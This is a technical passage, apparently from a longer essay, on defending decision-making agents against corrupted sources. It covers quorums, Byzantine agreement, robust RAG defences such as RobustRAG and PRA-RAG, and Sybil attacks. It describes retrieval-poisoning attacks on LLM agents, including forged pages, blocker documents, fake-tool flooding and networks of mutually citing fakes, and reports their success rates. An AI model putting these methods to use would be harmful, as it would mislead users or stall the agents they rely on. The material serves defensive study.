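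In small networks, the best attack can depend on how common intruders are. According to the 2013 analysis, an attacker who doesn't know how the receiver combines reports and tries to make each report as misleading as possible should use a one-sided attack when intruders are rare enough. The compromised sensors then change every "no intruder" report to an alarm and leave real detections unchanged.

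The compromised sensors in this model only reverse their own detections, which are sometimes wrong. An attacker who knows whether there is an intruder needs fewer sensors, because every compromised sensor can then report the opposite of the truth. With P_d = 80% and P_f = 20%, such an attacker blinds the receiver with 37.5% of the sensors, the same figure at which Huber's cap fell to 1 in the package example. With less accurate sensors (P_d = 60% and P_f = 40%), one sixth is enough. The author of a forged web page usually knows the truth, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for an agent that reads the web.

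Like the package-installing agent faced with contradictory reports, the receiver slows down long before the reports become uninformative. Suppose P_d is 80%, P_f is 20%, and the receiver starts at even odds and waits until it is 95% sure either way. If all sensors are honest, it needs about five reports on average. If 30% of the sensors reverse their reports and the receiver correctly allows for this, it needs about 27. If 40% do, it needs about 99.

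### Reconstructing a changing state

Machines and power grids change over time, and each sensor usually measures only part of their state. Engineers describe such a system by the equations

x(k + 1) = Ax(k)

yᵢ(k) = Cᵢx(k) + eᵢ(k)

where x(k) is the state at step k, A describes how it changes, yᵢ is the reading of sensor i, and Cᵢ describes what that sensor measures. The attack eᵢ is zero for an honest sensor and can be anything for a compromised one. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, state the condition for recovering x when up to s sensors are compromised. It is possible exactly when the readings of the remaining sensors, taken over time, would still determine the state after the removal of any 2s sensors.

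The factor of two arises because two candidate states might each explain the readings if a possibly different set of s sensors were false. The two sets contain at most 2s sensors between them, and the readings from all the other sensors fit both states. If those other readings determine the state, the two candidates must be the same. If s is half the sensors or more, there may be no other sensors, so recovery is impossible. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, gives the same limit.

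The power-line example from the discussion of false data injection doesn't meet this condition. Any two of its three meters determine both flows, but one meter alone does not, so the control centre can't correct a single false reading. From readings of 90, 40 and 100, it could tell that something was wrong but not which meter was wrong, because the residuals were equally large. To correct one false reading, it would need at least four meters, any two of which determined both flows.

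If exactly one meter is false, the agent would still know that the flows must be 60 and 40, 90 and 10, or 90 and 40. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) proves more generally that only a finite number of states can explain the readings if the state remains determined after the removal of any s sensors, instead of 2s. An operator could then look for an action that is safe in all of those states, which may be better than trusting one estimate or shutting down.

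Even when the condition holds, computation and noise remain practical difficulties. Mao and colleagues prove that finding the state is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large system. The problem becomes manageable if at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe each of the system's basic patterns of change. *An Optimal Graph-Search Method for Secure State Estimation* (Luo, Pajic and Zavlanos, 2019) gives a method that is guaranteed to identify the compromised sensors only if each false signal is more than twice the assumed noise limit, and in some systems the signal must be much larger. An attacker who stays below that level can still shift the estimate slightly without being detected.

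### Recovering the state from a minority

In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, Liu (2025) recovers the exact state of a simulated system in which four of the six sensors give false readings. The system has four unknowns, and four steps of accurate readings from any one sensor are enough to determine them all. Liu's method calculates a candidate state from each sensor separately and looks for candidates that agree. The two accurate sensors gave the same state and the other four gave four different states, so the method could identify the correct state.

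This worked because the false sensors didn't agree with one another. Their errors followed preset formulas, such as a large constant or a sine wave. An attacker who controls four sensors could instead invent one false state and make each sensor report what it would read in that state, so that four sensors would point to the false state and two to the true one.

Liu recognises this possibility but considers it very hard to achieve, because the attacker would have to know the system's equations and control the right sensors at the right times. That assumption is reasonable for some attackers, but the half-of-sensors limit applies to one who knows everything and can coordinate all the compromised sensors. Liu's result therefore adds a condition and does not overturn the limit. Liu also says the method succeeds against any attack if honest groups of sensors make up more than half of the groups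 it compares, which can't happen when half or more of the sensors are false.

A second method in the same paper keeps only candidates that change over time according to the system's equations. It needs less from the sensors but has the same weakness, because an attacker can calculate false readings that obey the equations, as the illusory attacks do.

The assumption that errors are uncoordinated is harder to defend for agents that read documents. Unrelated mistakes about a package will usually differ, so agreement between two sources is some evidence that they are correct. But one person who forges four reviews can make them all agree with no extra effort.

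### Decisions that change before an estimate breaks

A breakdown point measures resistance to unlimited error, but a small error can change a decision. Suppose the machine with five thermometers has to shut down if the median exceeds 21.5 °C. An attacker needs to control three thermometers to push the median arbitrarily far, but two are enough to raise it from 20 to 22 °C and stop the machine.

Carreau and colleagues attacked data from a trial in Mexico by deleting and repeating true observations. The trial had randomly assigned 16,560 businesses to receive access to small loans or not. The original analysis estimated the effect of the loans on profits at −4.71, with a 95% interval that just included zero, so there was no reason to expand the scheme. After 20 deletions and repetitions, which amount to 0.12% of the data, the estimate was 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker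 who read the second analysis would probably have expanded the scheme.

Nothing in the altered data was false, and the new estimate was not absurd. The attacker only had to change the sign of a modest effect, and the data were noisy enough that a few businesses could determine that sign. Carreau and colleagues found that noisier data were generally easier to manipulate.

The attack can also target a single estimate. In data on 404 areas of Boston, the researchers changed about 7% of the data and reduced the estimated effect of the number of rooms on house prices from 3.2 to 0.8, but the estimated effect of a house's age hardly moved. Someone who checked the other results for signs of tampering would have found little. Removing duplicates is not a reliable defence, because real data contain genuine duplicates and the attack can work by deletion alone, which is much harder to notice.

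The tests used ordinary Bayesian models without a bounded score. A bounded score might have made the attacks harder, but it could not have ruled them out, because it limits how much each observation can move the estimate but does not control how far the estimate is from the point where the decision changes.

That distance can be measured directly. In 2020, Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager proposed calculating the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion. An agent with a few sources can do the same by trial, dropping reports until its decision changes. In the package example, losing one of three favourable reports changes the decision, whereas an agent with five would have to lose three.

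## Requiring agreement among sources

An agent can also require a set number of its sources, called a quorum, to agree before it acts. Like an estimate with a high breakdown point, a quorum limits what a few corrupted sources can do, but the agent must use one quorum size to guard against both blocking and false reassurance.

### How large the quorum should be

Suppose an agent has n sources and acts on a claim if at least q of them support it. An attacker controls f of the sources, and up to e of the honest ones are mistaken. The agent doesn't know which sources are compromised or mistaken.

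When the claim is false, the attacker's sources and the mistaken ones may all support it, which gives it up to f + e votes. The attacker can't forge agreement if

q > f + e

When the claim is true, the same sources may all withhold their support, which leaves n − f − e votes. The attacker can't block the agent if

q ≤ n − f − e

A quorum that meets both conditions exists only if

n > 2(f + e)

With ten sources, one honest mistake and three sources under the attacker's control, q must be more than 4 and at most 6, so a quorum of 5 or 6 works. If the attacker controls four sources, q must be more than 5 and at most 5, which is impossible. For ten sources and one mistake, the attacker needs to control this many:

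| Quorum | Sources needed to pass a false claim | Sources needed to block a true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

A zero means that the honest mistake is enough by itself. If no honest source is mistaken, a single forged source can get a false claim accepted when the quorum is one, or block a true claim when unanimity is required. Wang and colleagues gave their search agents instructions that came close to requiring unanimity.

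The two numbers in each row add up to nine, so changing the quorum makes one attack harder and the other easier, as moving the action threshold did. Adding two reliable sources and raising the quorum by one makes both attacks harder.

If an agent has only two sources and one is faulty, no quorum can prevent both paralysis and false reassurance. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and false readings contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and keeps the system off if they disagree. One bad sensor can now disable the system but can't trigger it. This is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without the system.

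How many honest sources will be wrong is usually a guess. Suppose the attacker controls three of ten sources and each of the other seven is independently right 80% of the time, as in the package example. With a quorum of 6, the attacker can pass a false claim 15% of the time and block a true one 42% of the time. A quorum of 5 reverses these figures. If the honest sources are right 95% of the time, the figures for a quorum of 6 fall to 0.4% and 4%. Errors that occur together make the results worse.

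### Separate machines that have to agree

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in networks of machines. They distinguish safety, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. When machines have to agree, safety means that no two honest machines make different decisions, and liveness means that they eventually make a decision. False reassurance is like a failure of safety and blocking is like a failure of liveness, although a sudden stop can also be dangerous for an agent such as a moving car.

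The condition n > 2(f + e) applies to one agent that reads every source itself. Several machines that must reach the same decision are harder to protect, because a corrupted machine can send each of the others a different message. "The Byzantine Generals Problem", a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, described this problem and gave rise to the term "Byzantine source". Unless messages are signed, the uncorrupted machines are guaranteed to agree only if n > 3f.

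Three machines can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose machine A sends an order, "act" or "stop", to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B receives "act" from A, but C claims to have received "stop". B can't tell whether C is lying or A sent two different orders, so it has to act in case A is honest. By the same reasoning, if C did receive "stop", it has to stop. When A is the traitor, the two honest machines therefore do opposite things. The same argument shows that a group of up to 3f machines can't tolerate f traitors, because the group can be split into three blocks of at most f, each playing the part of one machine.

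Signatures remove this ambiguity. If A signs its orders, C can't forge one, and B and C can compare the signed orders and see that A sent both. The honest machines can then agree on A's order however many traitors there are, as long as messages arrive within a known time.

If messages can be delayed for an unknown time, the machines need n > 3f even with signatures. A machine can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the f traitors may never answer. Any two sets of n − f replies share at least n − 2f machines. At least one of those must be honest, or the traitors could make the two sets support conflicting decisions. With ten machines and three traitors, each machine waits for seven replies, and any two sets share at least four machines, so at least one shared machine is honest. With four traitors, each machine waits for six replies, and two sets may share only two machines, both of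 them traitors. Engineers usually design such systems to give up liveness before safety, so they stall when the network is slow.

The stricter limit matters for teams of agents, because a website can show different content to different visitors. One agent that reads ten sources can tolerate four malicious ones if the other six never err, but ten machines that must agree without signatures can tolerate only three malicious machines among them.

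### The truncated mean

A quorum gives a yes or a no, but some agents need a probability. One way to combine probability estimates from several sources is the truncated mean, which discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, as officials do with scores in some judged sports. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, worked out when this rule is the best possible.

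In their model, n experts each answer yes or no to a question, and k of them are adversaries who know the truth, see everyone's answers and work together. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in any way. If x experts answer yes, the truncated mean discards k yes answers and k no answers, which gives

forecast = (x − k) / (n − 2k), limited to between 0 and 1

With ten experts and three adversaries, six yes answers give a forecast of 3/4, and seven or more give 1.

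Guo and Kong measure how much more error each rule makes than an observer who sees only the honest answers and knows how their errors are related. They look for the rule that keeps this extra error smallest in the worst case. If error means the distance between the forecast and the truth, the truncated mean is optimal as long as adversaries are not too common. For experts who are right 80% of the time on a question with even odds, the limit is 37.5%, the same share at which forgeries made the package reports worthless. Above that limit, the best rule ignores the experts and always gives the same answer.

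The worst-case extra error is 0.20 with no adversaries, 0.27 when they make up 20% of the experts, 0.35 at 30%, and 0.50 at 37.5%, which is no better than guessing. It depends on the proportion of adversaries, not on the number of experts, because the honest experts may all make the same mistake.

If error means squared distance, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the best rule is more cautious. For ten such experts, three of them adversaries, its forecast never goes above 65%, even if all ten answer yes. With one adversary, it never goes above 77.5%. An agent that needs a forecast of 95% to act would never act on these, so the rule prevents false reassurance by paralysing the agent. To use this rule, the agent must also know the experts' accuracy and the prior odds. Without this information, the best it can do is always answer 50%.

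Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, show that much of this caution would remain without adversaries. When two honest forecasters' information may be related in any way, the rule with the smallest worst-case error ignores both forecasts and always answers 50%, with an extra squared error of 0.25. If their information is independent once the truth is fixed, a simple formula based on their log-odds keeps the extra error to about 0.026. An agent that can establish this kind of independence can therefore reduce its worst-case extra error by a factor of about ten.

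### When only one source knows

Guo and Kong's positive results require the honest experts to be equally accurate. If experts may differ in what they know and can report any probability, a single adversary can make the panel useless.

Suppose one honest expert knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, the other honest experts know nothing, and there is one adversary. Each reports a probability that the answer is yes. If the answer is yes, the informed expert reports 100%, the uninformed ones report 50%, and the adversary reports 0%. If the answer is no, the informed expert reports 0% and the adversary reports 100%. The agent sees the same set of reports in both cases, so it can't do better than 50%, however many honest experts there are. With m possible answers, m − 1 adversaries are enough to have the same effect.

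A quorum also fails when an expert and an adversary each make a claim that no other source supports. With a quorum of one, the agent accepts either claim, and with a quorum of two it rejects both. This could plausibly happen with a software package, because the person who finds a hidden flaw may be the only one who knows about it. The agent needs a way to recognise that person without counting votes.

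### Answering from one passage at a time

RAG systems usually put all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a forged passage can change how the model reads the genuine ones. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) edited the passages given to a small Llama model that checked factual claims. The model was misled in 0.4% of cases with no corrupted passages, 36% with one, 54% with two and 72% with three.

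Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defence called RobustRAG that keeps the passages apart:

1. The system retrieves passages, usually ten, and divides them into groups, usually of one passage each.
2. The model answers the question separately from each group, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. The system discards those replies.
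3. The system combines the remaining answers by a method that limits how much any one group can contribute.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Votes on free text are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for handling this.

With keyword aggregation, the system extracts the important words from each answer and counts each word at most once per answer, so repetition within a passage adds nothing. It keeps only words that appear in enough answers and asks the model to answer the question from those words alone.

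With decoding aggregation, the system combines the answers as it writes. For each group, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. One group can add at most 1 to a token's total, whatever its passage contains. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the system uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents.

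### What the certificate promises

Each RobustRAG certificate applies to one test question, with its retrieved passages and known correct answer. It guarantees that the final response will contain the correct answer whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages, and wherever those passages rank in the results. The main experiments allow one corrupted passage in ten. The attacker may know the question, the model and the defence.

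A majority vote is simple to certify. An injected passage displaces the lowest-ranked genuine one, which leaves nine genuine votes. If the correct answer leads by more than one vote among those nine, a single forged vote can't change the result.

For keywords, Xiang and colleagues sort the words in the nine honest answers into three groups: those certain to survive the count, those certain to fail, and those the attacker can cause to survive or fail. They then run the model with every possible combination of words from the third group, and certify the question only if every response is correct. If the third group has more than 15 words, they usually treat the question as uncertified.

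These are the percentages of questions answered correctly, using majority votes for multiple choice and keywords for the rest:

| Model and questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 80% | 76% | 70% |
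| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | 65% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 59% | 54% | 37% |

A certified accuracy of 38% means that the guarantee covers 38% of the test questions. RobustRAG may still answer some of the others correctly under attack. When the researchers attacked Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA with an injected instruction, ordinary RAG answered 5% of questions correctly and the keyword version of RobustRAG answered 72%. Across their tests, the attacker's chosen answer appeared in at most 15% of RobustRAG's responses. These were existing attacks, not designed to defeat RobustRAG. A better attack might do more damage, but it couldn't push accuracy on these questions below the certified figure.

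The guarantee weakens as the attacker gains control. On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy stayed above 50% with three of ten passages corrupted, but the short-answer results in a similar test fell to zero with five. Altering a passage does more damage than injecting one, because alteration can remove the most useful passage, while injection pushes out the lowest-ranked one. If the attacker can alter one passage, Mistral's certified accuracy falls from 71% to 59% on multiple choice and from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA.

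The method loses more accuracy on long answers. When GPT-3.5 wrote short biographies, the method lowered its quality score from 77 to 59 out of 100 without an attack, and the certified score was 24. The method also works poorly on questions that need facts from several passages, because no single group contains the whole answer. Larger groups improve accuracy when there is no attack, but each forged passage then corrupts a larger share of the votes.

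RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It makes ten calls to the model instead of one, but each call processes only one passage. Certification takes much more computation, but it happens only during testing.

A deployed agent can't calculate this certificate because it doesn't have the correct answer, but it can check the margin of a vote. If the winning answer leads by more votes than the attacker could control, the honest votes alone would have chosen the same answer, though the honest sources may still be wrong.

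### Whether an abstention counts as a failure

Xiang and colleagues count a final response of "I don't know" as wrong, so their certificate covers blocking as well as false reassurance. A certificate that accepted abstentions would be easier to obtain, but an attacker could still stop the system from answering.

RobustRAG discards abstentions by individual sources. This should help against jamming, because a blocker document that makes the model answer "I don't know" removes only its own group's answer.

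In the quorum rule, a silent source can't help to pass a false claim, but it does leave a true claim one vote short. If u honest sources have nothing to say, the condition becomes

n > 2(f + e) + u

A mistaken source therefore reduces the margin by twice as much as a silent one. If the attacker controls three of ten sources and another is mistaken, the only workable quorum is 5 when one source is silent, and no quorum works when two are.

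An agent can lower its quorum when many sources give no answer, but that makes forgery easier. For short answers, RobustRAG discards abstentions and keeps a keyword if it appears in at least 20% of the remaining answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. If only five answers remain, one is enough, so an attacker who controls a single answer can get a forged keyword through. The model also receives the honest keywords, so it may still answer correctly.

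If a person can easily take over, an agent can abstain more often and set its quorum high enough to prevent forged agreement. If stopping is itself dangerous, the quorum must also be low enough that an attacker cannot block agreement.

### Later defences

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares RobustRAG with several later methods. TrustRAG (2025) filters out suspicious passages using the typical features of poisoned text and the model's own knowledge, so it works less well on subjects the model knows little about. InstructRAG trains or prompts the model to explain which passages are useful. The PRA-RAG method forms many small combinations of passages, represents each as a point in space, and picks one from the densest cluster that contains more than half of the points.

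They tested the defences against PoisonedRAG, with about 20% of the retrieved passages forged. These are averages over three sets of questions, and the "neither" columns show the remaining responses:

| Defence | Mistral 7B: correct | Attacker's answer | Neither | Vicuna 7B: correct | Attacker's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 37% | 37% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 63% | 15% | 22% | 37% | 8% | 55% |
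| InstructRAG | 24% | 17% | 59% | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| TrustRAG | 57% | 7% | 36% | 45% | 6% | 49% |
| PRA-RAG | 54% | 2% | 44% | 55% | 1% | 44% |

InstructRAG clearly reduced the attacker's success compared with no defence, but it didn't raise the share of correct answers for either model. It mostly replaced the attacker's answers with other failures. Tan and colleagues don't say how many of these were refusals and how many were wrong answers, so the table doesn't show how often each defence stops the system from answering.

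The best defence also depends on the model and on which failure matters more. With Mistral, RobustRAG gave the most correct answers but repeated the attacker's answer far more often than PRA-RAG did. With Vicuna, PRA-RAG was better on both measures. RobustRAG was also the slowest of the four defences timed, taking about 26 seconds per question compared with 6 for PRA-RAG.

PRA-RAG also has a guarantee, but it holds only if more than half of the combinations contain no forgery. With eight passages in combinations of three, one forged passage leaves 35 of the 56 combinations clean, but two leave only 20. The guarantee also limits only how far the selected point can move and does not ensure that the answer is right. Under attack, the certified limits ranged from about 0.8 to 2.3 radians. Two points 1.57 radians apart have a similarity score of zero, so a limit near or above that figure rules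 out very little.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) finds the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another and gives them to the model together. To find this set, the system has the model answer from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. If two sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents, since attackers usually find it harder to get their documents to the top of the search results.

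If the second model detected contradictions perfectly, this method would select exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. For an imperfect detector, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a malicious document approaches zero as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth of them are corrupted. The detector must also rarely report a contradiction between two honest answers. By their formula, the permitted rate of such errors falls as documents are added, from about 6% with eight honest documents to about 3% with sixteen. The detector they use misclassifies about 9% of pairs on a standard benchmark and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Some of those errors don't involve contradictions, so its rate of false contradictions may be lower, but the benchmark results don't establish that it meets the condition.

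The proof also assumes that a malicious document leads to an answer that contradicts the honest ones. This is reasonable for an attacker who wants to promote a false answer, but a blocker document only has to produce "I don't know", which may not contradict anything. It could then stay in the selected set and reach the model alongside the genuine documents, where it might prevent the model from answering. The guarantee therefore covers false reassurance better than blocking.

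### RobustRAG against evolved attacks

Wang and colleagues tested RobustRAG against their evolved attacks on 100 questions from HotpotQA, counting a question as affected if the attack led to either adoption or paralysis. Filters for suspicious keywords and improbable text made almost no difference, because the forged documents were fluent. The researchers report "moderate suppression" from RobustRAG. Warning the agent about the attacker's strategies worked better, leaving 53% of questions affected for Qwen-Turbo and 17% for GLM-5.1.

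This does not contradict RobustRAG's certificate, which covers particular questions and doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail. HotpotQA's multi-document questions are also hard for RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage could answer, and suggested splitting complex questions into simpler ones first. The warning also had an advantage because it described the attacks the agent was about to face, which a real defender would seldom know.

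One of the evolved strategies was to create a network of fake documents that all support the same false claim. Isolating passages does not protect against this if the forgeries outnumber the useful genuine documents, because each forgery gets a separate vote.

### Voting among several models

Several models can also vote on an answer, which works well when the attacker controls only some of them. Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers on different random samples of the same data and added adversaries that always gave the opposite of the majority's answer. The classifiers were right about 85% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right about 96% of the time. A single model trained on all the data reached about 98%, so the vote protected against corrupted models but was not the most accurate option when none were corrupted.

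Plain averaging became much less accurate as the number of adversaries grew. But when only a few adversaries answered at random, averaging did better than the rule designed for the worst case, which was too cautious.

Voting helps much less when the attacker controls what the models read. In tests of CorruptRAG, the attack that labels the correct answer as outdated, each of four models gave the attacker's answer on at least 85% of the questions. So on at least 70% of the questions, three or more of the models must have been deceived, and a majority vote would have been wrong. The groups of five image networks described earlier had the same weakness.

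Four models that read the same forged page can count as four corrupted sources in the quorum formula, even though the attacker wrote only one page. RobustRAG avoids this by basing each vote on a different passage, and a group of models could do the same by having each model search different sources. Using different models that share sources mainly protects against faults in the models themselves.

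## When counting sources fails, and what can be added

The guarantees of robust aggregation depend on assumptions about the sources, such as that they are distinct and that the honest ones rarely err together. Breaking one of these assumptions is often easier than outvoting the honest sources. For example, an attacker who controls four sources can defeat a quorum of five by creating one more.

### One attacker with many names

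Large computer networks often give the same task to several machines, so that no single faulty machine can decide the result. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur pointed out that this protection disappears if one machine can join under many names. He showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic conditions such as all participants having equal resources.

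The open web has no such authority, and pages cost almost nothing. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions, describe a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, though the company may not have built them all. The aim was to influence search engines and chatbots, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026).

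In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much additional apparent sources help an attacker. They put fabricated pages recommending a product or service among ten search results. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the attacker's choice in 39% of cases after reading one such page, 55% after two that looked like separate sources, and 77% after three. Repeating a single page made almost no difference, so removing duplicates would not have helped. Across 13 models, three pages that cited one another succeeded more often (37%) than three that only agreed (25%), even though the citations showed that the pages were not independent.

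Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily misled of the 13 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's choice. The experiment also assumed that the fabricated pages had already reached the search results. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) tested part of that step by adding groups of differently worded fakes to the candidates found among 21 million Wikipedia passages. Two search systems then ranked the candidates, and on average about four of the ten passages that reached the model were fakes. No quorum is workable when ten sources include four fakes and one honest mistake.

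Flooding can also block an agent by hiding the genuine tools it needs. Many agents find tools by searching a catalogue, and *ToolFlood* (2026) fills the search results with fake tools whose descriptions match a wide range of requests.

### Making names expensive

An agent can count publishers instead of pages, which would give 200,000 pages on one site a single vote. The attacker then needs a new domain name for each vote, at perhaps $10 a year. Falsely reassuring the package-installing agent, which takes six forgeries, would still cost only about $60. A deposit, a verified legal identity or a long publication record is harder to fake, but requiring one also excludes honest newcomers, such as a researcher who sets up a site to warn about one dangerous package.

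Judging sources by how often they agree does not solve the problem. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) examines four established algorithms that weight sources by their estimated reliability. One of them offers some protection against a single false source, but it fails when enough sources make the same false claim, because each additional source gives the claim more weight.

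Testing sources works better than counting them. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a directory of AI agents in which five to ten colluding agents called one another repeatedly to look popular. They gained most when the directory ranked agents by usage alone, and much less when it also counted how well agents performed. But such tests need tasks with checkable results, and a patient attacker can pass every test and lie only when the stakes are high.

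### Where a report came from

Reading the reports more carefully can't replace knowing their origin. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this with two reports that are each right 70% of the time. Both say "yes", and the agent starts at even odds. If the second report copies the first, the agent should be 70% sure. If the reports are independent, it should be

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%

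sure. The text is the same in both cases, so any rule that looks only at the text must give the same answer, and that answer will be at least seven percentage points wrong in one of them.

Bara then tested the effect of copying with a language model. A small Claude model read memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue, and a program combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. When the program treated all the estimates as independent, 94% of ranges based on one estimate contained the true figure, but only 26% of those based on 32 estimates from the same memo did. With a program that tracked which memo each estimate came from, between 85% and 94% of ranges contained the true figure.

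A filter that grouped similar reports was a poor substitute for that knowledge. Its count of distinct groups shifted by 1.4 on average when the reports were written differently, but by only 0.04 when there were four times as many memos behind them.

Provenance, a record of where a report came from and who handled it, adds information missing from the report's text. Digital signatures can make such a record hard to forge, but they prove only who signed. Two signers may rely on the same unrecorded source, and a trusted signer may be the attacker. In 2024 a developer found a back door in xz Utils, a compression program used by many Linux systems. A maintainer who had spent more than two years earning trust had put it there. Several accounts had earlier pressed the original maintainer to share control. The same people probably controlled all of them, which would make the pressure a Sybil attack.

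### Models that make the same mistakes

Even Bara's better-informed program became somewhat overconfident, because one model had read every memo and its errors tended to repeat (correlation 0.72). Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

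The formula given earlier for correlated sources, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), turns these shared errors into an equivalent number of independent voters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models that judged which of two responses was better. These are their results on 400 pairs of responses:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote correct |
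|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Including weaker models added independent information but also more wrong votes, so the panel of eleven did slightly worse than the best three. On a second set of questions, about safety, the strong models had less of an advantage and the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% correct against 68.0%.

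*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. On two other tests, the panel did worse than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is too low for an agent with a 95% threshold.

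Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when Kohli trained them on the correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar loss. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

These errors were made without an attacker, but they suggest that a falsehood that deceives one strong model will often deceive another, as CorruptRAG's did. A second check adds more if it works differently from the first. Running a program's tests, for instance, does not depend on a language model's judgement.

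### Facts with only one source

An agent that requires two sources to agree would reject a maintainer's first notice of a security flaw, because no other source has reported it yet. When only an attacker has written about a subject, as with the hot-dog ranking, the attacker can falsely reassure the agent.

In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. It examined 128 answers from each model on contested topics. About 70% repeated contested or false claims from sites run by or aligned with the Kremlin. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a separate study by the think tank Demos, in which about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet, and 52% rebutted them. The two studies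 used different questions and measures, so the difference between their results doesn't show how much the lack of other coverage matters.

GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude, which helps against known publishers but not new ones. For a fact that one party controls, such as a package's latest version, an agent can check that party's signature instead of counting sources. For other facts, it can report the claim with its single source, and abstain only if it would otherwise have to act on the claim.

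### Questions that need several passages

RobustRAG works poorly on questions that need several passages. Splitting such a question into steps, so that the sources can vote on each one, takes more evidence. Suppose an agent may install a package only if three separate facts about it are true, and it wants to be 95% sure of all three. If the facts are independent, it must be about 98.3% sure of each. Starting from even odds, with honest sources that each have a likelihood ratio of 4, that takes three sources per fact, or nine in all:

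0.985³ ≈ 95.5%

One forged objection to any of the three facts lowers that fact's probability to 94.1% and the combined probability to about 91%, which blocks the agent. The attacker still needs only one forgery and can now aim it at whichever fact has the fewest honest sources. Asking a model to read all the passages together avoids the extra votes but loses the protection of isolating them.

### Small shifts that look like noise

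Robust rules limit the influence of readings that lie far from the rest, so an attacker can do more damage by staying close. Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg demonstrated this in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) on models trained by many computers together. At each step, every computer proposes a correction to the shared model, and honest proposals vary because the computers see different data. The corrupted computers all shifted their proposals in the same direction, but by less than some honest proposals deviated. With 20% of the computers corrupted, the attack reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 50%, despite defences designed for Byzantine sources.

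The median shows why this works. Suppose 100 sensors measure the same quantity with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, and an attacker makes 20 of them read 1.5σ too high. About one honest reading in 15 is at least that high, so no forged reading stands out. The median moves to the point that has 50 of the 80 honest readings below it:

Φ(shift/σ) = 50/80, so the shift is about 0.32σ

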